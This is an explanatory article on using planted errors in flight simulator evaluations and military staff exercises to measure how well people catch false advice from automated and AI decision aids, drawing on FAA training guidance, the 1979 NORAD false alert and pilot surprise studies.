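# Scripted failures in flight simulator checks and military staff exercises as tests of how people scrutinize AI advice

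## What a planted failure in a rehearsal can measure

Flight simulator checks and military staff exercises are rehearsals in which organizers deliberately cause problems and watch how people respond. An airline crew flies a simulated trip while an instructor makes equipment fail at chosen moments. A headquarters staff works through an invented crisis as prepared messages arrive, some of which may be false. Military planners call each planted item an inject, a term that also fits a scripted engine failure. These rehearsals are offline tests, meaning they run apart from real operations, so a missed error harms no one.

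Pilots and military officers now take advice from computers, some of it from artificial intelligence (AI), and the advice is sometimes wrong. Organizers of a rehearsal who can simulate an engine failure can also plant a bad recommendation and count how many people catch it. Whether that count predicts anything about real operations depends on what kind of error they plant, what else they count, how many people they test and how often the errors appear.

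### Loud failures, silent failures and false advice

When an instructor cuts the right engine of a simulated airliner just after takeoff, the nose swings to the right, the engine gauges fall and a warning sounds. The pilots know almost at once that something has broken, so the exercise almost entirely tests what they do next.

Suppose that, in an exercise, a planning tool recommends that a brigade commander cross a river at dawn by a certain bridge. The route looks sensible and the timings add up. But an engineer reported two hours ago that the bridge is down, and the report is in another officer's inbox. No warning appears on the commander's screen, so the commander has to think of doubting the recommendation before any skill at checking it can matter.

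The dead engine is an announced equipment failure, and the bridge is false advice: a wrong warning, report or recommendation that looks valid. A silent failure falls between the two, as when a sensor freezes at a believable value or an alarm that should sound stays quiet. Catching a silent failure takes a habit of checking other instruments without a particular reason to. Catching false advice also takes some willingness to overrule a machine that has just supplied a reason to act. A crew that handles engine failures superbly therefore hasn't shown that it would catch false advice.

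Silent failures and false advice tend to draw out two kinds of error, which the psychologist Linda Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report for NASA. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following an automated instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence.

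*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes real cases of automation bias. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a movie, and the driver died in the collision. This was roughly an omission error, although the driver had also ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. The British Post Office case is closer to a commission error. A faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, produced false shortfalls that led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People accepted the system's figures even though it was far more likely that the figures were wrong.

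The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. It gets less attention in discussions of AI oversight, perhaps because a person who overrules a computer looks diligent, but it can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues include a case of bias against automation, involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, alongside their cases of overreliance.

### Why a catch rate needs a partner

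The natural score for a planted-error test is the catch rate, the share of planted errors that people detect and refuse to act on. It means very little without the false rejection rate, the share of correct items that people reject, because someone who rejects everything catches every error.

If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, an officer who refuses all 100 has a catch rate of 100 percent and a false rejection rate of 100 percent. An officer who decides each one by coin toss scores about 50 percent on both. A third officer refuses 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 4 of the 80 right ones, for a catch rate of 80 percent and a false rejection rate of 5 percent. Only the third officer can tell good advice from bad, but a ranking by catch rate alone would put the officer who refuses everything first.

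Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick signals out of noise, separates two things that a catch rate runs together. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell the two kinds of item apart. The criterion is how much suspicion it takes before the person says no. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where z turns a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. For the third officer this gives 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5.

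Suppose that officer then attends a lecture on AI mistakes, and afterwards refuses 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 9 of the 80 right ones. The catch rate rises from 80 to 90 percent, which would look like an improvement in a training report. But d′ is still about 2.5, so the officer has become warier without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Only the responses to the 80 correct recommendations reveal this, so a rehearsal that plants and scores only errors cannot distinguish better judgment from general distrust.

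Extra wariness may still be worth having. If following a wrong recommendation could sink a ship and refusing a correct one causes a ten-minute delay, a commander should want staff who refuse often. To judge whether the wariness is worthwhile, the organizers need to know how often staff make each mistake and how much harm it does.

### What twenty clean results can rule out

Rehearsals are expensive and the samples are small. If 20 crews each face one planted error and all 20 catch it, the observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate among all such crews could be higher.

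If the true miss rate is p, and the crews are independent of one another, the chance that 20 in a row catch the error is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 20 times. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

So if all 20 crews catch the error, the result is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 14 percent, or roughly one crew in seven. If one crew misses it, the same kind of upper bound is about 22 percent.

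Medical researchers meet this problem when a small trial of a new treatment turns up no side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a simple expression for the zero-event case, partly because the user can choose the level of confidence. For the 20 crews, 90 percent confidence gives a bound of 11 percent and 99 percent confidence gives 21 percent. For samples above 30 there is a shortcut, the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* states it as 3/n, the approximate 95 percent upper limit when none of n people has an event.

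The bound shrinks slowly as more crews catch the error. Getting it below 5 percent takes 59 crews without a miss, and getting it below 1 percent takes 299. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one crew in a thousand would miss the error would take close to 3,000 crews, again without a miss. Testing five crews on four errors each is not equivalent to testing twenty crews, because a crew that is careless about the first error is probably careless about the rest, so its four results are not independent.

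The same guide to side effects tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, and the question also applies to rehearsals. A staff officer may fail to act on a false recommendation only because they never opened it. Unless graders record whether people noticed the error and why they declined to follow it, they will count inattention as catching the error. The bound also covers only the planted error, presented the way the organizers presented it.

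### One error in five, one error in a thousand

Organizers who have a staff for only one afternoon cannot wait for rare errors, so they plant many, perhaps in one item out of five. In real operations a decent system might be wrong once in a thousand recommendations, so an officer who looked at 20 a day would see a bad one about every 50 working days.

Suppose the third officer, who catches 80 percent of bad recommendations and rejects 5 percent of good ones, reviews 1,000 recommendations. If one in five is wrong, the officer refuses 160 bad ones and 40 good ones, so four refusals in five are justified. If one in a thousand is wrong, the officer refuses about 50 good ones and has an 80 percent chance of catching the single bad one, so only about one refusal in 60 is justified. The officer is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, colleagues will notice that the objections are nearly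 always mistaken, and the officer probably will too. The officer would then probably object less often.

Laboratory work on visual search gives good reason to think they would not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent raised the miss rate fourfold. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of trials or fewer. Training does not remove the effect, which researchers have also found in radiologists and airport security officers. Targets are even rarer in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women, whereas a standard laboratory search has a target in half of its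 trials.

Researchers have more than one explanation for why people miss targets more often when they are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, treat it as a shift of criterion, in which people demand more evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Under either explanation, a rehearsal with many planted errors would overstate how well participants catch errors when they are rare.

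It is hard to say how much better it makes them look than they are. Looking for a knife in an X-ray image differs from judging a route plan, where the error may be a contradiction between two documents that each look normal. The effect probably runs in the same direction for false advice, but the fourfold figure should not be applied there.

One possible remedy is to plant errors in real work so that people keep encountering them. Results in screening are mixed. Of seven methods that one group tried in the laboratory, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* returns to the idea, while describing the low-prevalence effect as stubborn. A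 further difficulty in a military headquarters is that somebody may act on the planted item.

### The NORAD alert of 9 November 1979

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on its operational warning displays. NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began the alerting and checking procedures for a real one. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, explained the episode to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown.

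Data from other sources exposed the scenario. The faulty display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the early-warning satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected no missiles, though both systems were working normally. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command center saw anomalies within 60 seconds because some sensor data reached them directly, without going through NORAD's computers. An emergency conference judged the attack false in under six minutes.

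US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* why checking satellites against radars is such a strong test. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars track a solid object, so one fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both.

No nuclear forces went on higher alert. But ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger."

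Investigators never fully established how the test data got into the live system. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of work that they could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. To separate testing physically from the live system, the Air Force installed a $16 million offsite test facility with computers equivalent to those in the mountain, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

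Before that facility opened, test data passed as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The memos in *NORAD False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) describe the second case, in which an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test. Those involved recognized the problem at once because the organizers had notified all participants 72 hours ahead and put warning lights on. Those warnings were sound safety practice, but they make the incident nearly useless as evidence of how well people spot false data they have no reason to expect.

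The November alert is better evidence because nobody had warned the duty officers, but it is only one catch in one trial, so the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is 95 percent. It also gives no false rejection rate, which is how often the officers would dismiss a real warning. In 1979 the command posts held 78 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. None was an attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning unread would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem after a faulty chip caused another false alert in June 1980. They asked whether the same controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had preceded it.

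Only an offline test can answer that question, because its organizers can simulate a real attack as well as a false one. But they must also simulate the satellite and radar data. In 1979 the satellites and radars were not part of the simulation, so their data could contradict the false report. In a rehearsal, the people who write the false report also decide whether any other source contradicts it and how hard that source is to find.

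## How airlines script and grade a simulated flight

Airlines have written scripts like this since the 1970s, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a detailed method for writing them. The instructor or evaluator who runs the script also plays everyone outside the cockpit, including the air traffic controller and the airline's dispatcher. So a pilot who calls the dispatcher to check a doubtful fact is talking to the person running the test.

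### From a NASA experiment to a training method

In 1975 and early 1976, Pat Ruffell Smith and colleagues at NASA put volunteer airline crews through complete trips in a training simulator. They wanted to study human error and had no training course in mind. Lauber recalls in *Issues Related to Line-Oriented Flight Training* that one captain called it the best training he had ever had. Another pilot had always believed that a captain should take the controls in an emergency, but he learned that it can be better to let the copilot fly while the captain deals with more pressing matters.

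The crews flew at two levels of workload. According to *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors*, the number of errors varied greatly from crew to crew, and crews made more errors on average at the higher workload.

Northwest Airlines was already training whole crews together, and NASA exchanged data with it. Lauber reports that many Northwest pilots wrote on questionnaires that they had caused most of their difficulties in the simulator themselves. The FAA issued its first guidance on this kind of training in 1978 and revised it in 1981, according to the FAA's *Line Operational Simulations* (1990). The training became known as line-oriented flight training (LOFT), "line" being the industry's word for ordinary scheduled flying.

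### What crews know beforehand and what they can lose

The older test is the proficiency check, in which pilots periodically fly set maneuvers and handle set emergencies, such as an engine failure on takeoff. They know roughly what is coming, and they have to pass. The airlines' trade association, the ATA, objected in *Line Operational Simulations* (1994) that a fixed package of maneuvers covers only some of the skills a pilot needs. It attributed at least 70 percent of airline accidents and incidents over the previous 20 years to weaknesses in coordination, workload management and decision-making.

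In LOFT, a complete crew flies a full trip in real time without knowing which problems will arise. The instructor does not interrupt and gives no passing or failing grade. The FAA calls this "no-jeopardy" training, but a pilot who performs badly must correct the weakness before returning to work. Lauber conceded that somebody always has to decide whether the crew did well enough. In 1990, the FAA allowed airlines to substitute LOFT for every other proficiency check.

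A line operational evaluation (LOE) is the same kind of flight, but it is graded and a pilot can fail it. The FAA introduced it for the Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), a voluntary alternative to the traditional training rules. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) justifies the LOE on the grounds that most accidents come from a chain of errors that builds up over a flight. A test made of separate maneuvers doesn't give such a chain time to form.

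Crews in an LOE do not know which problems they will meet, but they may get hints. According to the FAA's current guidance, *Flightcrew Member Line-Operational Simulations* (2015), most airlines use the briefing to quiz pilots on operational issues in the coming flight, such as when they need an alternate airport. These questions can give the crew some idea of which problems to expect.

*Error Management Training* (Thomas, 2005) measured how often instructors told pilots in advance what a simulator session would contain. Trained observers watched 40 sessions at an airline that flew mostly short routes. Pilots flew a LOFT flight and practice exercises on the first day and took a proficiency check on the second. Instructors briefed 69.5 percent of the exercises beforehand on the training day and 80.3 percent on the check day, so pilots got more warning on the day with higher stakes. The training-day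 figure combines the LOFT flight with the practice exercises, so it doesn't show how much the crews knew about the LOFT problems.

With or without a briefing, the crews noticed nearly every problem the instructors planted. They missed the problem in 0.2 percent of 656 exercises and spotted it within a minute in 97.6 percent. Thomas attributes this to pilots expecting trouble in a simulator. The FAA describes many of them as "hypervigilant". Researchers have also tested how Boeing 747 pilots respond when familiar emergencies come without warning.

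The same crews were much worse at noticing their own mistakes. The observers recorded 277 errors. Instructors pointed out 19.1 percent and nobody in the simulator noticed another 31.4 percent, so the crews caught only about half themselves. Like false advice, a pilot's own error usually comes without a warning light, so this lower figure is probably the better guide to how these crews would handle a bad recommendation. It is only a rough guide because many of the errors were small. Crews failed to notice 77 percent of errors in callouts, which are short spoken confirmations, and a missed callout often has no noticeable consequence.

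### Building the script

The FAA's current method is non-binding guidance that draws heavily on the airline association's 1994 paper. Designers first choose objectives, which may be technical, such as landing with one engine, or may concern crew resource management (CRM), the effective use of people, equipment and information. For flights about automation, the FAA suggests testing whether pilots recognize that the autopilot or automatic throttle has failed and take over by hand if necessary. Its suggestions don't include a working system that gives a plausible but wrong recommendation.

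The designers then search NASA's confidential reporting system, the airline's own voluntary reports and routinely recorded flight data for real incidents that would exercise those skills. Airlines commonly base next year's scenarios on last year's reports. This keeps the flights realistic, but it favors problems that somebody noticed. If a crew followed a bad recommendation and still landed safely, they may never have learned there was anything to report. Flight data would expose some of these cases, such as an approach flown too fast, but probably not a poor choice between two airports that worked out because the weather held.

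Some scripts contain false information, mostly in the paperwork. Lauber suggested putting errors into the fuel and weight documents, because such errors occur on real flights. The FAA suggests giving crews an improper fuel load to correct. A wrong fuel figure on a form is the closest thing in these methods to false advice. It looks like any other figure, and the crew can catch it only by comparing it with something else, such as the fuel gauges. The FAA has another reason to simulate the paperwork. Audits of real flights found that crews deal with 40 percent of a flight's risks before takeoff.

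Designers turn the chosen incidents into event sets, which are segments of the flight that they can write and test separately. Each event set has a trigger, the condition that starts the problem, and supporting events, which are usually the ordinary work of that part of the flight. It may also have distractors, which draw the crew's attention away from something else that is happening or about to happen. Designers can leave these out if the trigger is very disruptive.

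They also have to decide how much help the crew will get from the manual. Some problems have a procedure that fixes the fault, such as lowering the landing gear by hand. Others have a procedure that only keeps the fault under control, so the crew has to keep watching it. Some have no procedure, and the FAA's example is choosing another airport when weather rules out the planned one. A decision aid would be most useful for problems like this, but its mistakes would also be harder to spot because the crew has no standard answer to compare with its recommendation.

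The FAA distinguishes simple problems, which end once the crew has dealt with them, from complex problems, which affect the rest of the flight. The distinction goes back to Lauber, who watched a crew lose an electrical circuit on a Boeing 727. They diagnosed the failure correctly and did the immediate tasks, but forgot that the circuit also powered the gauge showing the position of the flaps, the wing panels that extend for landing. On approach they looked at the dead gauge, concluded that the flaps themselves had failed, and began extending them with the backup system. They realized the flaps were fully down only when the captain noticed how much engine power the plane needed to stay in the air.

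This exercise included a silent failure within an obvious one. The crew handled the obvious electrical failure but then trusted an instrument they had good reason to doubt. The exercise would have looked like a success if the instructor had stopped it after the electrical failure.

### The winter flight

The FAA's worked example is a winter flight in the northwestern United States, divided into eight event sets from departure to parking. The weather at the destination is barely good enough for landing. The crew has to arrange deicing, taxi in poor visibility and take off from a short runway near rising ground.

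The simple problem comes before the airplane leaves the ramp. One engine has a hung start, which means it lights but doesn't reach idle speed. It starts on the second attempt, and the crew needn't think about the problem again. The evaluator can instead substitute a missing engine-speed reading or an anti-icing valve that fails to open, so pilots who have heard about the flight from colleagues can't be sure which fault they will get.

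The complex problem occurs in the fifth event set, at cruising altitude, when an engine suffers a severe compressor stall, a breakdown of the airflow through it. The crew has to fly on one engine for the rest of the trip. In the FAA's outline of good performance, the pilot flying recognizes that they cannot return to Seattle and works out the time and distance to Eugene, Oregon, and the other pilot runs the engine checklists. They then descend, prepare the cabin for a possible evacuation, make a one-engine approach and land. The stall therefore affects four of the eight event sets.

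The hung start and the compressor stall are both announced failures. In the outline, the crew never receives a false weather report or a mistaken recommendation from the airline. The flight is a demanding test of whether two people can collect information, share the work and reach a sensible decision, but it gives them little reason to ask whether the information is true.

After the script is written, at least two crews fly it. The crews and instructors fill in rating forms, and the designers revise the flight. Two crews are enough to reveal a missing radio call or an impossible timetable, but they reveal very little about how often crews in general would miss a planted error. Even if both crews caught it, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate, calculated as it was for 20 crews, would be about 78 percent.

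The FAA must approve an LOE before an airline uses it. It can also approve event sets individually, which lets the airline recombine them without new approval. If designers write two flights of six event sets each, and the airplane's condition matches wherever one event set ends and the next begins, an evaluator can switch between the flights at any of those points, which gives 64 possible sequences. The FAA advises airlines to update their scenarios at least once a year and says that a pilot should not normally fly the same scenario twice.

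### Points for difficulty

Varying the flights can be unfair, because one pilot could fail a hard version while another passes an easy one. To address this, one airline described by the FAA gives each event a difficulty score, from 1 to 3 for noncritical events and 4 or 5 for critical ones. A normal descent scores 1 and an evacuation scores 5. The designers add up the scores for the whole flight and swap events until the total falls within an acceptable range, such as 35 to 45.

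On this scale an unreliable speed indication scores 3, which makes it a noncritical event, like a runway change or a holding pattern flown by hand. That score may be sensible, because once pilots know the reading is wrong, following the procedure for it may be no harder than flying a holding pattern. But they first have to realize it is wrong, and a believable false speed can lead them to fly dangerously slowly or fast.

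The total also doesn't show what kind of difficulty a flight contains. If the designers of a 40-point flight replace an unreliable speed indication with the holding pattern, the flight is still worth 40 points, but it no longer requires anyone to doubt an instrument. An airline could keep every flight within the range for years without testing that skill. The scale is meant to make evaluations fair, and it may do that reasonably well, but success on a 40-point flight doesn't by itself show that a pilot is skeptical.

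### What the evaluator writes down

The FAA wants evaluators to grade specific actions they can see or hear. For example, they record whether the copilot reported the airplane's weight and balance at the right time and in the right way, instead of giving a general mark for "communication".

The sample grade sheet for the compressor stall has nine items. One is whether the crew considered its options and chose a suitable airport, and another is whether the pilots set limits and made a backup plan. The evaluator rates the crew from 1 to 5 on each item or marks it "not observed". Ratings of 1, 2 or "not observed" require a written comment. Each pilot also receives separate marks for technical skill and CRM. The original plan was to give a problem like the compressor stall a single grade, but airlines found this awkward and now usually grade each phase of flight.

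Crews get credit on these sheets for checking that an evaluator can observe. An evaluator can grade a copilot who looks up the weather and says "that's below limits". But a captain who silently compares two sources and decides that the recommendation is fine may look the same as one who accepts it without thinking. Asking the crew to explain decisions aloud would help, but it would also encourage them to check more than usual.

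Grading can also miss poor checking because of how the FAA treats CRM. An LOE must assess CRM, but the airline does not have to make it pass or fail. The airline can instead assume that bad CRM will nearly always cause a technical failure, which the evaluator can record with CRM as a contributing cause. That assumption seems reasonable when two pilots fail to coordinate a one-engine landing. It works badly for advice, which is usually right even when nobody checks it. A crew that never checks advice will land safely whenever the advice is good, and the evaluator will have no technical failure to record.

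The sheet also has no item for rejecting correct information. Evaluators could notice and write down such a mistake, but the form would not produce a false rejection rate.

### How well evaluators agree

A grade is useful only if another evaluator would give a similar one. The FAA requires airlines to train LOE evaluators with exercises that check whether they grade alike. It also says that grading specific behaviors has allowed airlines to train evaluators to judge CRM as consistently as technical skill, but it gives no figures.

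The FAA reports that experienced evaluators can largely agree about which behaviors matter in a given event set, and infers that grades based on those behaviors will probably be reliable. That agreement doesn't fully support the inference, because two evaluators can agree that a crew should discuss its options and still disagree about whether a hurried remark counts as a discussion. The FAA adds that crews who fly the event sets often rate the importance of the behaviors differently from the experts.

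Raw agreement can also flatter evaluators when nearly everyone passes. Suppose two evaluators each pass 95 percent of crews and pick the failures at random. They will agree on about 90.5 percent of crews by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two evaluators actually agreed on 93 percent of crews, kappa would be (0.93 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An airline that reported only the 93 percent would make its grading look much more reliable than it was.

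In Thomas's study, instructors acknowledged 76.6 percent of the errors that observers recorded on the training day and 64.4 percent of those recorded on the check day. Some instructors no doubt saw an error and thought it too minor to mention. The figures don't establish that instructors missed the rest, but they are a reason to want two independent graders, or a recording, before trusting one person's count. The problem would probably be worse for false advice, since the evaluator has to judge why a crew did something as well as what it did.

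### First look and evidence-based training

An ordinary simulator session can overstate a pilot's everyday skill, because the pilot may have just practiced. The AQP addresses this with "first look" testing. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *14 CFR Ch. I (1–1–24 Edition)* (2024), defines it as an assessment of a pilot's performance on chosen flight tasks before any briefing, training or practice on them in that session. The test looks for skills that have faded, partly because too much time passes between training sessions.

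Suppose an airline tests pilots on one-engine approaches as soon as they arrive and again after practice. If many do badly the first time and well the second, the first score is a better guide to how they would have flown the approach with passengers the previous week. An airline could test responses to false advice the same way, planting the bad recommendation before any lecture on the faults of decision aids, since the lecture would put everyone on guard. This first look removes the effect of recent practice, but pilots would still expect trouble because they would know they were in a simulator.

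The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, published a manual on evidence-based training in 2013. Under this approach, airlines use accident reports, flight data and training results to decide what crews should practice. Instructors grade general competencies, such as communication and problem-solving, and put less weight on whether a pilot can repeat a fixed list of maneuvers.

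European Union rules adopted in 2020, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) helped to draft, allow an airline to replace the usual recurrent simulator checks with evidence-based training if its regulator approves. The program has at least six modules over three years, each with an evaluation phase as well as training. In the United States, the AQP serves much the same purpose. It is also voluntary, and the FAA requires a participating airline to keep collecting data and to show that any departure from the traditional rules is at least as safe.

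Grading competencies could help instructors assess how crews scrutinize advice, because they can credit good checking during any event in the simulated flight. But a crew may earn a high mark for problem-solving by handling an engine fire well, without ever receiving bad advice. An airline that wanted to know how its crews treat a wrong recommendation would still have to include one in the script.

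### An event set with false advice

The event set below is the author's illustration and not part of any airline's program. It uses the FAA's format and could replace the later part of the winter flight. The two airports are invented. The decision aid is a program on the pilots' tablet that ranks the airports a flight could divert to.

| Part | Script |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An engine fails at cruising altitude. The aid recommends Alder, 15 minutes away, and ranks Birch, 25 minutes away, second. |
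| False advice | Alder's instrument landing system is out of service, and the cloud is too low to land there without it. The aid has not loaded the notice. |
| Distractor | As the recommendation appears, a flight attendant reports a passenger with chest pain. |
| Supporting events | The crew runs the engine checklist and begins to descend. The controller asks where they want to go. |
| Evidence open to the crew | The notice is in the preflight papers and in Alder's recorded airport information. The dispatcher will confirm it if asked. |
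| Graded behavior | Before committing to Alder, a pilot checks its landing system against a source other than the aid and tells the other pilot that the airport is unusable. The crew then chooses Birch. |

The recommendation has to be tempting. Alder is closer, the airplane has lost an engine and a passenger may be dying, so a sensible crew would want the advice to be right. The evidence against it also has to be somewhere a crew would look on a real flight, because the event set would mainly test luck if the notice were in a manual that nobody opens in the air.

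The controller's lines need careful scripting too. On a real flight, the controller at Alder would probably mention the broken landing system as the airplane approached. If the evaluator, playing the controller, mentions it straight away, the crew has no chance to discover it themselves, but never mentioning it would make the flight unrealistic. The script could have the controller raise it ten minutes after the crew commits to Alder. A crew that had not checked would then have to turn toward Birch with less fuel and a sicker passenger, and the evaluator could record a clear miss.

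The captain might choose Birch just for its longer runway, so the choice alone doesn't count as a catch. The evaluator should note which sources the pilots opened and ask about their reasons afterwards.

Other crews should fly a matching version in which Alder's landing system works and the aid's advice is correct. Going to Birch then means ten extra minutes on one engine with a sick passenger aboard, for no benefit. Running both versions gives a false rejection rate as well as a catch rate.

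An airline would have trouble using the pair in a graded LOE because the version with false advice is harder, and the FAA wants alternative events to be similar in difficulty so that no pilot fails because of a harder script. The sample difficulty scale has no entry for a wrong recommendation, so the designers would have to invent a score before they had any data on how many crews miss it. Starting with LOFT would be easier, since the airline could assign the two versions at random without affecting anyone's grade.

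## Boeing 747 pilots facing familiar emergencies without warning

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, wanted to find out why trained crews had mishandled emergencies in several well-publicized accidents. They tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and published the results in 2013. All 18 responded correctly when an emergency was presented the way airlines drill it, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergency came in a form they had not met in training.

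The three emergencies were an aerodynamic stall, low-level wind shear and an engine failure on takeoff. In a stall, the wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Wind shear is an abrupt change in the wind, which near the ground can leave an airplane too slow with little height in which to recover.

In the sessions Kinney (2018) describes in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events*, nine captains and nine first officers flew in their normal roles. A pilot working for the researchers took the other seat and did nothing unless the participant asked. The participants responded appropriately and much alike in the routine versions, but their responses were less appropriate and more varied in the unexpected versions, and some could not tell what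 kind of event they were in. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that they also took longer to respond in the unexpected versions.

Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills don't require pilots to recognize the emergency. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall only has to carry out the procedure.

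A perfect score from 18 pilots on the drilled versions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15 percent, by the same 95 percent bound used for 20 crews. The difference between the two versions is better supported than either score. These pilots had shown that they knew the procedures, so ignorance can't explain the errors. But we can't tell from the study how often 747 pilots in general would make them.

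Kinney also criticizes the setup. On a real flight deck the other pilot would speak up, and a captain wouldn't normally wait for a first officer's orders in an emergency. The researchers had also told the pilots that they weren't assessing anyone's personal skill, which may have made the pilots try less hard. If these conditions were the same in both versions, they can't easily explain the difference between the two, though a silent partner probably hurts performance most when the pilot is confused.

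The study's main limit as a test of how people treat advice is that all the dangers were real. No aid recommended a plausible but wrong course, and disbelieving a warning was never the right answer. A pilot who instantly believed every alarm might have done very well, though that habit would be a weakness if an alarm were false.

### The same stall, with and without warning

Casner's team gave the pilots no warning and also made the circumstances unfamiliar. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tried to isolate the effect of the warning. They put 20 airline pilots through the same stall twice, once announced and once by surprise, with half the pilots getting the surprise first.

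The pilots began with a briefing on stall recovery and practiced it in the simulator. For the announced stall, the researchers told the pilots that something would stall the airplane as it crossed a landmark. For the surprise stall, they said the experiment had moved on to illusions of movement, and asked for a climb at the landmark. About five seconds before the airplane got there, they asked the pilot to rate any sickness on a scale mounted low in the cockpit. While the pilot looked down, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots.

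The researchers scored each recovery on four criteria drawn from the FAA's procedure. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots met each one.

| Criterion | Announced stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Began by lowering the nose, without strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose promptly and enough to keep the stall warning from returning | 10 | 5 |
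| Used the trim control to help hold the nose down | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen of the 20 pilots met fewer criteria in the surprise stall than in the announced one, and none met more. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. Some of that delay must come from the sickness question, because the pilots were looking away from their instruments. Distraction seems a weaker explanation for starting with the wrong control, although the experiment can't rule it out.

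The errors were departures from procedure, and all the pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. They had practiced the procedure in the same session, so they can hardly have forgotten it through disuse. Pilots said afterwards that believing a new phase had begun took them out of "performance mode". A pilot taking a proficiency check presumably stays in that mode throughout.

Kinney and David O'Hare, who supervised the thesis, dropped the distraction and gave 22 private and commercial pilots engine failures with and without warning. Diarra and colleagues report that no pilot crashed when the failure was expected, while 45.5 percent crashed or attempted a water landing when it was unexpected. These pilots flew alone in a fixed simulator, so the rate would not apply to an airline crew. The pilots also scanned their instruments less after the unexpected failure, which would make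 false advice harder to catch.

*Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) described airline pilots who reacted wrongly, or not in time, when a critical situation surprised them. In a later experiment on surprise, Martin and other researchers sounded a false cargo fire bell and then a loud bang as 18 pilots neared the height at which they had to abandon a landing in bad weather. About a third of the pilots flew the next few moments badly, some by delaying the climb away.

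There was no fire. Kinney suggests that the bell may have confused the pilots as much as it startled them, but the researchers took no physical measurements that could distinguish the two. They rang the bell to startle the pilots and measured the altitude lost, so the result doesn't show which pilots doubted the alarm.

### Practice that varies

Landman's group then tested whether unpredictable and varied practice would help, comparing it with predictable practice. Ten airline pilots did each kind. The simulator behaved like a light twin-propeller airplane, which most of the pilots did not know well.

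Everyone flew 14 short practice runs, six with an engine failure during takeoff, four with an engine failure on approach and four with a rudder failure on approach. The instructors told the predictable group what would fail and how to respond, and announced each repeat. They told the varied group only that something would go wrong, and explained the failure after the first run of each pair. They also changed the timing, wind and fault details for this group, and mixed up the order. Both groups flew for about half an hour.

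In the main test, one engine gradually lost power after the takeoff began, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Landing was the hardest part because an airplane with uneven thrust needs speed for its control surfaces to keep it level and straight, but pilots normally slow down to land. Neither group had practiced a solution to this.

Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four landed elsewhere and four lost control in the air. The difference in runway landings is 70 percentage points, but because the groups are small, the 95 percent interval runs from about 27 to 87 points. Varied practice very probably helped, though how much is uncertain.

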